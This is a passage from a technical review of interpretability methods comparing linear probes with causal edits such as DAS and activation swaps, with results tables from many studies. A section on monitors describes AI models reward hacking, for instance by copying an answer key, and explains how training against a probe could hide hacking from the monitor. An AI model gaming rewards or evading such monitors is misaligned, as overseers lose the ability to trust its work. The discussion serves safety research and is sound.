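|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 44 (77) | 43 (74) | 35 (45) | 29 (35) |
| Random subspace | 33 (33) | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | 26 (26) |
| Units | 63 (84) | 63 (80) | 47 (58) | 33 (43) |
| Principal components | 52 (81) | 64 (81) | 37 (56) | 32 (44) |
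| Sparse autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 54 (70) | 38 (55) | 32 (44) |
| DAS | 77 (93) | 76 (88) | 54 (65) | 31 (35) |
| Semantic program | 76 (92) | 71 (89) | 52 (64) | 38 (46) |

DAS generally did best, though for the carry in Gemma it did no better than swapping the whole vector at its best layer. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than units. The figures for addition also differ between versions of *MIB*. DAS has an advantage because it can train its directions on the same kind of outcome that the benchmark measures, while the sparse autoencoders were trained beforehand without labels. The benchmark's baselines don't include a linear probe, so its results don't show how much DAS gains over the supervised method that needs the least compute.

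*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with nonlinear components substantially improved variable localization in a later competition on the same benchmark. Muratore and Mathis still use only linear subspaces because, they argue, a more flexible mapping makes a successful swap weaker evidence about the network.

Bhalla and colleagues compared how well different methods, including probes, steer a model's writing. They used 210 open-ended prompts and ten topics, such as yoga and San Francisco, and counted an edit as successful if the topic appeared in the text. To compare methods fairly, they measured each edit's size relative to the length of the original activation. Their probes were 100% accurate on training and test data for every topic, but steering along the probes' weights needed much larger edits than the most successful methods did. The logit lens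 and a trained variant of it generally did best, with success rates of about 50% to 60% before the text became noticeably less coherent.

This outcome measure suits the logit lens, which edits the activation to favour a chosen output token. In one example, a strong edit made Gemma-2-2B repeat "Yoga", which counts as a success even though the text is useless. Plotting success against coherence reveals such cases. Asking the model to write about the topic beat every edit when judged on both, so steering success alone is a poor reason to choose one of these methods. An experimenter who wants to know where the model represents yoga still needs an edit, since a prompt changes activations throughout the model.

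## When a concept can be read but is not used

Disagreements between probes and edits are easiest to interpret when a network's task has a known solution. The experimenter can then list the steps in advance, probe for each one, and calculate what the output should be after a swap. Two studies from 2026 did this, one with arithmetic and one with brackets.

### Finding a digit in another base

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to convert a number to another base and report one of its digits. The prompt gives the number N (0 to 999), the base B (2 to 30) and the digit position D, counted from the right and starting at 0. The answer is

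⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means taking the remainder after division by B. With N = 345, B = 12 and D = 1, the steps are 12¹ = 12, then 345/12 = 28.75, which rounds down to 28, and finally 28 mod 12 = 4. Three ten-layer transformers with different random starting weights answered 99.83% of questions correctly on average, for combinations of numbers and bases that they had not seen in training.

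If these networks follow the formula, its intermediate results should appear in their activations. D comes last of the three inputs, so the activations at its token can depend on all of them, and linear probes read both quotients there:

| Quantity | Best position for the probe | R² of the probe | R² from the raw inputs | Largest gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | D token, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 98% |
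| N/B^D | D token, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 33% |
| ⌊N/B^D⌋ | D token, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Answer | Output, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 89% |

The raw-input column is for a linear regression on N, B and D themselves. The last column gives the fraction by which training reduced the gap between each network's R² and a perfect 1, at the layer where this fraction was largest. For example, a rise in R² from 0.94 before training to 0.96 after it would reduce the gap by a third.

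For the quotients, training never closed more than about a third of the gap, and some probes did almost as well on the untrained networks, which can't have learned the formula. Random layers mix the inputs in many ways, which gives a linear probe far more features to use than the three raw numbers. The probes' data also contained only ten bases, and Darade and Thorat split it at random, so the same combinations of base and digit position occurred in both training and test data. A probe could therefore partly memorise the value of B^D for each combination.

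To find out what the networks use, the researchers first blocked attention from the output positions, where the networks predict the two digits of the answer, to the D token. Blocking it in every layer lowered accuracy to 32%. Blocking it only in layers 4 to 9 had almost no effect, but blocking it only in layers 0 and 1 lowered accuracy to 73%. The output therefore depends on information taken from the D token in early layers. This could be D itself or a quotient, because the probes could already read the quotients in those layers.

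A swap can distinguish these possibilities. In attention, each position computes a query, a key and a value. How well one position's query matches another's key determines how much of the other's value it receives. Darade and Thorat took the D token's keys and values from a second prompt, the donor, and gave them to the output positions in every layer, leaving the D token's own activations unchanged. The table shows the results, with example donors for an original prompt of (345, 12, 1), whose answer is 4.

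| Donor differs only in | Example donor (N, B, D) | Donor's answer | Original answer kept | Donor's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | (100, 12, 1) | 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Base | (345, 7, 1) | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Digit position | (345, 12, 0) | 9 | 0% | 99.84% |

If the output positions were reading a quotient from the D token, the first donor would have given them 8 instead of 28, and the answer should have changed. The networks evidently read only the digit position from that token. The swap replaced everything the output positions read from the D token, so the result doesn't depend on the direction of any probe. This matters because the probes were unpenalised regressions, which can find directions that have no effect on the output. The near-perfect result for the digit position shows that the edit works when the route does carry the information.

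A search for the attention links the task needs gave a similar result. About 20% of the candidate links were enough for 93.4% accuracy, and in these reduced networks N, B and D mostly reached the output positions by separate routes.

Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens at the output positions, so the networks may still divide and round there. They claim only that the information the output receives from the D token is not the quotients found there. An experimenter who used only probes would have concluded that the network computes the quotient at the D token and passes it on.

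### Matching brackets

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies networks that predict the next symbol in a balanced sequence such as ([{}]). A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open, which the paper calls the top of the stack. Two other quantities describe the same structure. Depth is the number of brackets still open, which is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 after each symbol of the example. Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree formed by the nesting.

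The networks have two layers with one attention head each, and a residual stream of up to 64 coordinates. They chose the right closing bracket at least 98% of the time, even when the matching opening bracket was ten or more positions back. At a closing bracket, the second layer's attention put about 98% or more of its weight on the top of the stack.

Linear probes read depth better than distance. On ordinary test data, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. The R² for distance was negative, which means that always guessing the average would have given smaller errors, so distance was at best weakly decodable in this network. Depth was easier to read in the networks trained on harder sequences, with an R² between 0.71 and 0.89.

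Removing the depth direction from the residual stream of these harder networks did not lower accuracy. In the basic network, removing eight directions associated with distance lowered accuracy by 0.015, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 0.485. In the harder networks, masking the single attention link to the top of the stack lowered accuracy by 0.967 on average, compared with 0.014 for a random link. The remaining accuracy was about 1 in 20 with 20 bracket types and 1 in 40 with 40, as expected from guessing the type, so the link must carry the type of the open bracket.

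These results do not establish that the networks use the top of the stack but ignore depth and distance, because Sharma and colleagues tested these variables with different kinds of edits. They masked an attention link to test the top of the stack, but removed directions from the residual stream to test depth and distance. A probe could also read the top of the stack from the residual stream with 100% accuracy, yet removing its direction there again had a much smaller effect than masking the link. This type of removal therefore largely fails to detect the use of even the one variable that the networks certainly need.

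Another problem is that the depth and distance probes were fitted to the output of the final block. If the directions were also removed there, the second layer's attention had already found the open bracket, and the removal could affect only what the output matrix computed. Attention could have used depth and distance to find the bracket, and the removal would not have shown it.

A further experiment suggests that something like this happens. Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the queries and keys of the second layer. Attention to the top of the stack fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 directions and by 0.89 when they removed 32. Keeping only those directions was also harmful. They conclude that attention probably uses the geometry that the probes found. However, they did not compare these removals with random ones, and 32 directions are half of the space. Removing random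 directions from the residual stream had done a lot of damage, so it could do the same in the queries and keys.

The attention link is clearly necessary. Depth and distance seem unnecessary once attention has found the open bracket, but they may still be necessary for finding it. The layer where attention finds the bracket can also vary, since one network with a different random seed learned to do this in its first layer.

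### Features behind the probe and features behind the output

In larger models nobody knows the solution in advance, but an experimenter can still ask whether a probe's score and the model's output depend on the same parts of the network. Circuit tracing works backwards from a number, usually the logit of the next token, to the features that produced it. It replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a network that reproduces the MLP's output from a small number of active features, and follows the influence of these features through the model. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traced a probe's score instead of a logit.

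For each prompt, they traced the probe's score and the next token, and sorted the features into those that appeared only in the probe's graph, only in the token's graph, or in both. They then removed each set. The table gives the change in the probe's score in Gemma-2-2B and, in brackets, the share of prompts whose next token changed.

| Concept | Score before | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
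|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | −61.2 (0%) | −0.7 (100%) | −66.0 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −40.4 (0%) | +0.4 (100%) | −27.7 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | +5.1 (0%) | +0.5 (92%) | +10.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | −12.0 (25%) | 0.0 (100%) | −38.9 (67%) |

(The score for reasoning starts below zero, so a rise means that the removal weakened it.)

For toxicity, sentiment and reasoning, removing the probe-only features changed the score but never the next token. For truthfulness, it changed the next token in a quarter of the prompts. This fits with the result for Gemma-2-9B, where the truth probe's direction affected the model's answers. Llama-3.2-1B showed the same separation for the first three concepts, but its truthfulness probe was only 55% accurate, so the result for that concept means little.

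Palit and colleagues conclude that representing a concept and producing the output rely on circuits that don't overlap, but their table is evidence against this. About half of the features in each probe's graph were also in the token's graph, and for every concept except sentiment, removing these shared features changed the score more than removing the probe-only ones. The probe-only and token-only sets separate cleanly partly because of how Palit and colleagues formed them. A feature is in the token-only set because it affected the token and not the probe during tracing, so removing it mostly confirms that the tracing was accurate.

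The next token is also a narrow test of whether a model uses a concept. One of their examples is a neutral sentence about a harassment report that quotes something toxic, which the model might continue with "removed". A model could need to recognise toxicity to answer a later question, even if this doesn't affect the next word. To test use, an experimenter should choose an output that ought to depend on the concept.

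*Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) reports a case between used and unused. Harada and Hamada gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 60 statements from a personality questionnaire and asked it which of five traits each one describes. They then set the neurons most selective for a different trait to very high values, and those for the original trait to very low ones. For some traits, a probe's prediction changed to the new trait more than 80% of the time. The model's answers changed to the new trait at most about 50% of the time, and sometimes changed to a third trait, even though the edit covered the top 30% of neurons. So a probe's response to an edit is not a good substitute for the model's response.

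### Counting, with mismatches in both directions

In all of these mismatches, a probe succeeds where an edit has little effect. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) also found the opposite. They fine-tuned a vision transformer to count between one and ten black rectangles on a grid. A vision transformer divides the image into patches, treats each as a token, and adds an extra token, CLS, from which it reads the final answer. The researchers probed the tokens for the total count and swapped activations between images with different numbers of rectangles.

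| Token | Layers | Probe for the count | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Middle | Weak | Changes the answer |
| Object | Final | Over 90% | None |
| CLS | Middle | Over 90% | None |
| CLS | Final | Over 90% | Changes the answer |

Object tokens in the final layers can hold the count without affecting the answer because little or no attention remains to carry it to CLS. Huang and Chang suggest that CLS in the middle layers is still being written to by later attention. If so, later attention may overwrite the swapped count, as with Ferry and colleagues' edits to single cells. The count at CLS would then be part of the normal computation even though swapping it changes nothing.

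The results for the middle object tokens are the most surprising. In one test, two images had the same square in the same place, and one also had a second object. Copying the square's activation from the two-object image into the one-object image changed the answer from 1 to 2, so the token must carry some information about the rest of the image.

This information may not be the total count. When the source image had three objects and the target had one, copying the activation of their common object raised the answer to 2 but never to 3. The token might indicate only that there are other objects, in which case a probe for the exact count would do badly. The probes also had only 750 training images for 768 coordinates, so a lack of data could explain some of their low accuracy. "Used but not decodable" usually means that the particular probe, labels and amount of data weren't enough to find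 what the model uses.

In language models, a readable count can have no effect for a simpler reason. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) reports that the directions a probe uses to read counts are at right angles to the output matrix's rows for the digits. Moving the final activation along one of these directions can't raise any digit's logit, so the count affects the answer only if an earlier layer converts it into another form.

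Probing and editing results also disagree more in some models than in others. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe could read one direction in Chameleon-7B, a model for text and images, at every layer from 0 to 15. Editing that direction had the largest effect at layer 5, but the probe results gave no reason to choose that layer over its neighbours. In BAGEL, another multimodal model, probing did identify particular layers, but editing a single direction there had no effect.

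### The board in Othello models

Othello-GPT is the best-known case in which probes and edits agree. In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the model, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million random games written only as lists of moves. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time.

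When Li and colleagues probed for the colour on each square, linear probes did only slightly better on the trained network than on an untrained one, while nonlinear probes succeeded. They concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the network and labelled the discs from the point of view of the player about to move:

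| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

About half the time, black discs belong to the player whose turn it is. Black and white discs therefore have nearly the same average along the ownership direction, so a linear probe for colour can't use that direction.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that every probe score should be compared with a floor, the accuracy that can be reached from simple facts about the input. For the Othello probes, Garg used a classifier that was given who placed each disc but did not track which discs had been captured and flipped. It was 80% accurate for colour, so the linear probe, at 75%, did worse than a method that ignores captures. For "mine" and "yours" the floor was 81%, and the linear probe closed 92% of the gap between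 that floor and perfect accuracy, so it must have read the effects of captures from the activations.

#### Changing a disc

The edits tested whether the network uses this board. Li and colleagues changed the activations by gradient descent until their nonlinear probe reported a different disc on one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. If the edited board had ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's ten most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Nanda and colleagues used the same 1,000 test cases but added the linear probe's direction to the residual stream at every layer.

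| Edit | Average errors when flipping a disc | Average errors when erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient descent with the nonlinear probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding the linear probe's direction | 0.10 | 0.02 |

These results are stronger evidence than a change in a single answer would be, because one changed disc can make several moves legal or illegal at once, and the network got nearly all of them right. The edits even worked for boards that no legal game can produce, so the network can't have memorised the correct moves for them.

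Later work checked whether the network has another copy of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) removed the probe's two directions for each square after layer 5 and trained a new linear probe on what remained. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, so that layer had no second linear copy. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on multiple versions of the game and found that directions from a probe for one version could edit the board in another version nearly as well.

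Even here, the network's representation of the board doesn't account for everything the network does. Nanda and colleagues had to edit enough layers before the predictions changed. In the second half of the game, the network often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and the probes became less accurate. With few empty squares left, a simpler rule may be enough to find the legal moves. Editing the board still worked in the endgame, giving an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. The network therefore still uses the board at that stage, but probably alongside something else.

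### Reading the results together

A probe can succeed or fail, and an edit can have the predicted effect, some other effect or none. Each combination supports a different claim:

| Probe | Edit | What one can claim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Predicted effect | On the tested inputs, the model uses this representation as the concept | "Mine" and "yours" in Othello |
| Succeeds | Other effect | Something here matters, but it may not be the concept | Personality edits that lead to a third trait |
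| Succeeds | No effect | The information is here, but this edit found no use of it | Quotients at the D token |
| Fails | Some effect | The model uses something here that the probe missed | Middle object tokens in the counting model |
| Fails | No effect | There is no evidence for the concept at this stage | |

A successful probe alone does not support any of the causal claims in the table. Joshi and colleagues point out that a probe may predict refusal because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both the probed activations and the refusal.

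When a probe finds a concept but editing it has no effect, the strength of the evidence that the model doesn't use the concept depends on whether the edit could have revealed a use. Darade and Thorat showed that their edit could, because the same swap transferred the digit position almost every time. The bracket study could not show this for its removals from the residual stream, because removing a variable the network needs also had little effect. Experimenters should therefore try the planned edit on something the model is known to use at that stage. If the edit has no effect there either, the null result provides almost no evidence about whether the model uses the concept.

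When a probe fails but an edit has an effect, training the probe on different labels may reveal what the model uses, as it did for a model trained on Othello games. When the probe fails and the edit has no effect, the concept may still be represented at another layer or token.

### Monitors that need only a correlate

Some uses of a probe don't require showing that the model uses the concept. One is monitoring, where a probe runs alongside the model and raises an alarm when it detects the concept. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (Goodfire, September 2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing the intended task, for example by copying the answer key. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three open models on three agent benchmarks.

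The probe's direction is a difference of mean activations on simple synthetic examples of code. Goodfire reports that the probes work well beyond this training data and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the probed model's written reasoning. To check what the direction detects, the researchers looked for the internet text that activates it most and found passages about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and about a program that cheated by hiding information in an image.

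These passages make it less likely that the probe detects only some quirk of the code examples. But they are evidence about what the direction correlates with, not about whether it contributes to the hacking. The probe can still serve as an alarm, which Goodfire suggests using to pause a run or to find and fix training tasks that reward cheating. Both uses need only a signal that reliably accompanies hacking, because they change the run or the task rather than the activations.

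An evaluation of a monitor should therefore measure its errors on the kind of data it will face, with the behaviour as common as it will be there. Suppose a probe catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. If half of all runs involve hacking, 95% of its alarms are correct. If only 1% do, 15% of the same probe's alarms are correct.

Anyone who wants to prevent hacking by removing the direction has to show that the direction causes it, because removing a mere correlate would leave the behaviour unchanged. Causation also matters if developers train a model to avoid triggering the monitor. If the model can hack without using the direction, training could remove the signal but leave the hacking, which the monitor would then miss.

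## How an intervention can give the wrong answer

An edit can change a model's answer as predicted even though the model doesn't use the edited representation (a false positive). It can also leave the answer unchanged even though the model does use the representation (a false negative). Both errors have known causes, most of which produce signs that an experimenter can look for.

### A swap that switches on an unused coordinate

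Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second, which is 0 on every real input, and setting it to 1 would produce the answer that goes with the concept. The model normally gets that answer by a route that bypasses this activation.

Swapping either coordinate alone doesn't change the model's answer, because later layers don't use the first and the second is 0 in both the source and the base. But swapping along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, from the source (1, 0) into the base (−1, 0), does change it. The components along v are 0.71 for the source and −0.71 for the base, so the swap adds 1.41 times v, or (1, 1), to the base, which gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1 instead of 0, so the model gives the source's answer.

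Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. The direction v combines a coordinate that differs between the inputs with one that affects the output. Distributed alignment search (DAS) can easily find such a direction because it trains only on the effect of the swap.

Swapping the whole activation reveals the problem. It changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), but later layers don't use the first coordinate, so the answer stays the same. If swapping along one direction has a large effect but swapping the whole activation has none, the single-direction swap has probably created a new signal instead of transferring an existing one.

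Illusory directions can easily arise in the hidden layers of a transformer's MLPs. In GPT-2 Small, the matrix W_out turns 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden layer don't affect the MLP's output. Activations along some of these dimensions will differ between inputs with and without the concept, since the hidden layer retains much of the information in the residual stream. W_out can also change the residual stream in nearly any direction, including those that later layers use. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect to find illusory directions in most MLPs between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

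#### The evidence from GPT-2

They tested this on sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, then repeat one of the names and end with, for example, "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 Small completes this with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers use this to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but seemed to contribute little. The researchers ran DAS on the hidden layer of that MLP and on the residual stream after layer 8, looking in each for a direction for the name's position, and tested the directions on new names and sentence templates.

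| What they swapped | Fall in the logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: the DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: only the part that W_out reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: the whole hidden layer | −8% | 0% |
| Residual stream: the DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: only the part that the later heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: the whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

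(A fall of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. A negative fall means that it became more confident in the right one.)

The direction in the MLP has the signs of the illusion. Its effect mostly disappears without the part that W_out maps to zero, and swapping the whole layer slightly helps the model. The direction in the residual stream passes both tests. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the existence of such a direction is weak evidence about what the MLP has learned.

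They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Swapping one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, while swapping the whole hidden layer had almost no effect. They also showed that in layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit to the weights is nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction, and that this intervention stops working without the part of the direction that W_out maps to zero. This would explain why ROME can change a fact at layers where causal tracing doesn't locate it.

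#### The reply

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), written by the inventors of DAS and several colleagues, argues that these directions reflect the network's geometry and are not illusions. It also argues that the test for them rejects good directions too.

Wu and colleagues use a network from the original paper that copies its input x. Its hidden layer is (x, 0, x) and its output weights are (0, 2, 1). The input affects the output only through the third unit, so (0, 0, 1) is the obviously correct direction, and swapping the value along it from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output to 5. The part of this direction that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Wu and colleagues calculate that swapping along this part gives an output of only 1.8, so the test would wrongly classify the correct direction as illusory.

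That figure depends on leaving the part at its original length of 0.45. A swap along a direction requires a vector of length one, and rescaling the part to that length gives 5, so the correct direction passes. The illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 passes too. Because the network has a single output, the output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, and swapping along that direction always has the same effect on the output as swapping the whole layer. This network therefore can't show whether the test separates good directions from bad ones.

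This example shows a limit of the whole-activation test. Swapping the whole hidden layer works because the third unit carries the real signal, and swapping the illusory direction also works. If the whole swap fails, that is a good reason to distrust a direction, but a successful swap doesn't prove that the network uses that direction.

The reply's objections to the language-model experiments are stronger. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which Wu and colleagues would count as a failure to find anything. They also point out that a percentage fall in the logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50%, but the model's behaviour hardly changes. GPT-2 wasn't close to a tie on these sentences, though. Its average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A fall of 46.7% would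 leave odds of between 6 and 7 to 1. Several components with effects this large could together flip the answer.

The original experiment on facts trained each direction on one pair of prompts and tested it on the same pair. According to the reply, this training may have produced a direction that only returns the source's answer.

The name experiment is therefore good evidence that DAS can find a direction with a substantial effect in a layer that normally contributes almost nothing. It doesn't show that DAS would reach a high interchange accuracy there, and an experimenter who counted flips would have rejected the direction. The MLP may also really contain two signals that cancel out, though Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such signals too. They recommend searching the residual stream instead,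 since everything that earlier layers contribute at a position passes through it.

### Edits outside the normal range

The illusory swap produces (0, 1), an activation that no real input causes. Many other edits also produce activations outside the natural range. For example, if natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that swaps of single coordinates will eventually leave the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the axes. The paper also measures shifts away from natural activations for three common methods: adding a difference of means, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction,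 and a version of DAS that learns the size of its subspace.

Moving an activation outside the range that real inputs produce is often harmless. If an edit moves it along a direction that has no effect on later layers, that movement doesn't change the output. The danger is that the edit may activate a part of the network that is inactive on real inputs.

Grant and colleagues give an example with four input coordinates and two classes. Class A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). One of the network's three neurons computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), which is 0 for all four inputs. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the neuron's value to 0.5. The network changes its answer to A only because of this neuron, which plays no part in recognising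 the real class A inputs.

Such an edit can also have effects that the experimenter doesn't see. In an extension of the example, the same edit produces the intended class in some contexts and a third, unrelated class in others. Testing an edit in varied contexts helps, although nobody can test them all.

To keep edits closer to natural activations, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the DAS loss. The penalty grows with the distance between the edited activation and the average of natural activations in which all the variables have the intended values. On a language model, a small penalty brought edited activations closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. On synthetic data, directions trained with a version of this penalty transferred better to new classes. The researchers warn that an edit closer to the natural range may still involve hidden pathways.

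#### Planting pathways to test the tests

Nobody knows which successful swaps in an ordinary model succeeded for the wrong reason. To address this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added their own pathways to four language models. Each pathway becomes active only when a later activation goes further in some direction than it does on any test prompt, so the models' normal behaviour stays the same. Switching the pathways off after a swap shows whether the swap depended on them.

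They used two tasks. In one, the model continues a sentence such as "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". In the other, it chooses "is" or "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". For pathways that make individual neurons unusually active, the table shows the share of successful DAS swaps that got more than half of their effect from the planted pathways:

| Model | "He" or "she" | "Is" or "are" |
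|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

DAS therefore often selects an artificial shortcut over the model's own mechanism, especially if the natural signal is weak. These searches were in the residual stream, so searching there doesn't remove the risk when the unused pathway is in a later layer.

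Distance from natural activations was a poor way to detect successes that depended on a planted pathway. On the first task, the distance to the nearest natural activation detected them with an AUC between 0.21 and 0.46. An AUC below 0.5 means that these successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. This may be because planted pathways need only a small change to the activations, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

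In a better test, Liu and Chen rerun the edited model while forcing each MLP neuron after the edit to stay within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer. They then measure how much of the logit difference disappears. The test had AUCs between 0.82 and 1.00 when individual neurons left their range. It was unreliable when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, with AUCs between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. It also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it can't detect a hidden pathway through attention.

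In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful swaps of the usual kinds depended heavily on neurons outside their range. This suggests that one type of error is rare, since the same threshold detected 80% to 94% of the planted cases of that type. Cases with unnatural combinations could still be common, because the threshold detected at most 2.6% of them.

In the one exception, the researchers made DAS avoid the best direction and the largest principal component in Qwen2.5-7B, and 49 of its 154 successes on "is" and "are" depended heavily on such neurons. A direction found after excluding the obvious ones therefore needs extra checking. On GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers during training cut the share of pathway-dominated successes on the first task from nearly all to under 5%, but it didn't fix the searches that had to avoid the genuine direction.

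### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

DAS looks for a variable with a linear map, which can only rotate the activation and pick out some of its coordinates. A nonlinear map could find variables that a neural network represents in a more complicated way, but the test becomes meaningless if the map is unrestricted. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove, under assumptions they consider reasonable, that for any neural network and any algorithm, some map will align the two.

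Suppose a network adds i, j and k, and each input produces a different activation. The experimenter hypothesises that the network first computes i × j. A sufficiently flexible map can work roughly like a lookup table, identifying the input from the activation, calculating i × j itself, and letting the experimenter swap this product for another. It can then work out the answer the hypothesis predicts and return an activation that makes the network give that answer. The swaps succeed for every pair of inputs even though the network never multiplies anything. A nonlinear probe has the same problem when it computes the concept it is supposed to find.

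This fault shows when the same kind of map also succeeds for an incompatible algorithm or on a network with random weights. The simplest protection is to use linear maps, but this assumes that the network represents the variable linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had found a nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have nonlinear representations. The lack of examples is only weak evidence that none exist, because most researchers search with linear maps. An experimenter who uses a nonlinear map should keep it small, test it on new inputs, and report how well a linear map does on the same task.

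### Later layers that compensate

A model may depend on a component and still give the same answer without it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter language model from the Chinchilla family. They gave the model prompts that require a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top answer. To measure the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with the one it produced on another prompt.

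The total effect was smaller for most prompts and layers, even though replacing a layer also disturbs the later layers that depend on it, which would be expected to make the effect larger. The two measures were weakly correlated in all but the late layers. In one example, disrupting the attention sublayer in layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less.

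Suppose an attention sublayer adds 3 to the correct answer's logit. When an experimenter removes it, a later attention sublayer adds 1 more than usual, and a later MLP subtracts 0.5 less. The logit then falls by only 1.5, so an experimenter who measured only the final output would underestimate the first sublayer's contribution by half.

A direct effect much larger than the total effect is therefore a sign of compensation. Comparing each later component's contribution before and after the edit can confirm it. Holding the later components at their original outputs shows what the edited component contributes by itself, and removing both the edited component and the one that compensates for it shows whether the model depends on having at least one of them. For the networks trained on boards of objects, editing all of an object's cells at once served the same purpose.

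Later layers can also interfere with checks for false positives. Liu and Chen note that forcing neurons back into their normal range may itself cause those layers to compensate, so their test can give a misleading estimate of how much a swap depended on those neurons.

### Copies and incomplete edits

A concept can also survive an edit because the model already had a second copy. Suppose a network stores the subject's number twice, as a and b, with 1 for plural and −1 for singular. It answers "are" if the larger value is positive and "is" otherwise. For a plural subject, changing a to −1 leaves b at 1, so the answer is still "are". Changing both to −1 gives "is".

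Swapping in the opposite direction reveals the copy. For a singular subject, changing a alone to 1 is enough to make the network answer "are". So if a swap works in only one direction, redundancy is one possible explanation. Editing components in pairs or larger groups can test this explanation.

Testing attention heads one at a time can also miss important ones. Wu and colleagues used DAS to look for the position of the repeated name in the heads of GPT-2's layer 8. No swaps succeeded with a single head, and fewer than 20% succeeded with heads 6 and 10 together. Accuracy kept rising as they added more heads. They found the important heads by including all of them and leaving out one at a time. The logit difference can also reveal heads whose effect is too small to flip an answer.

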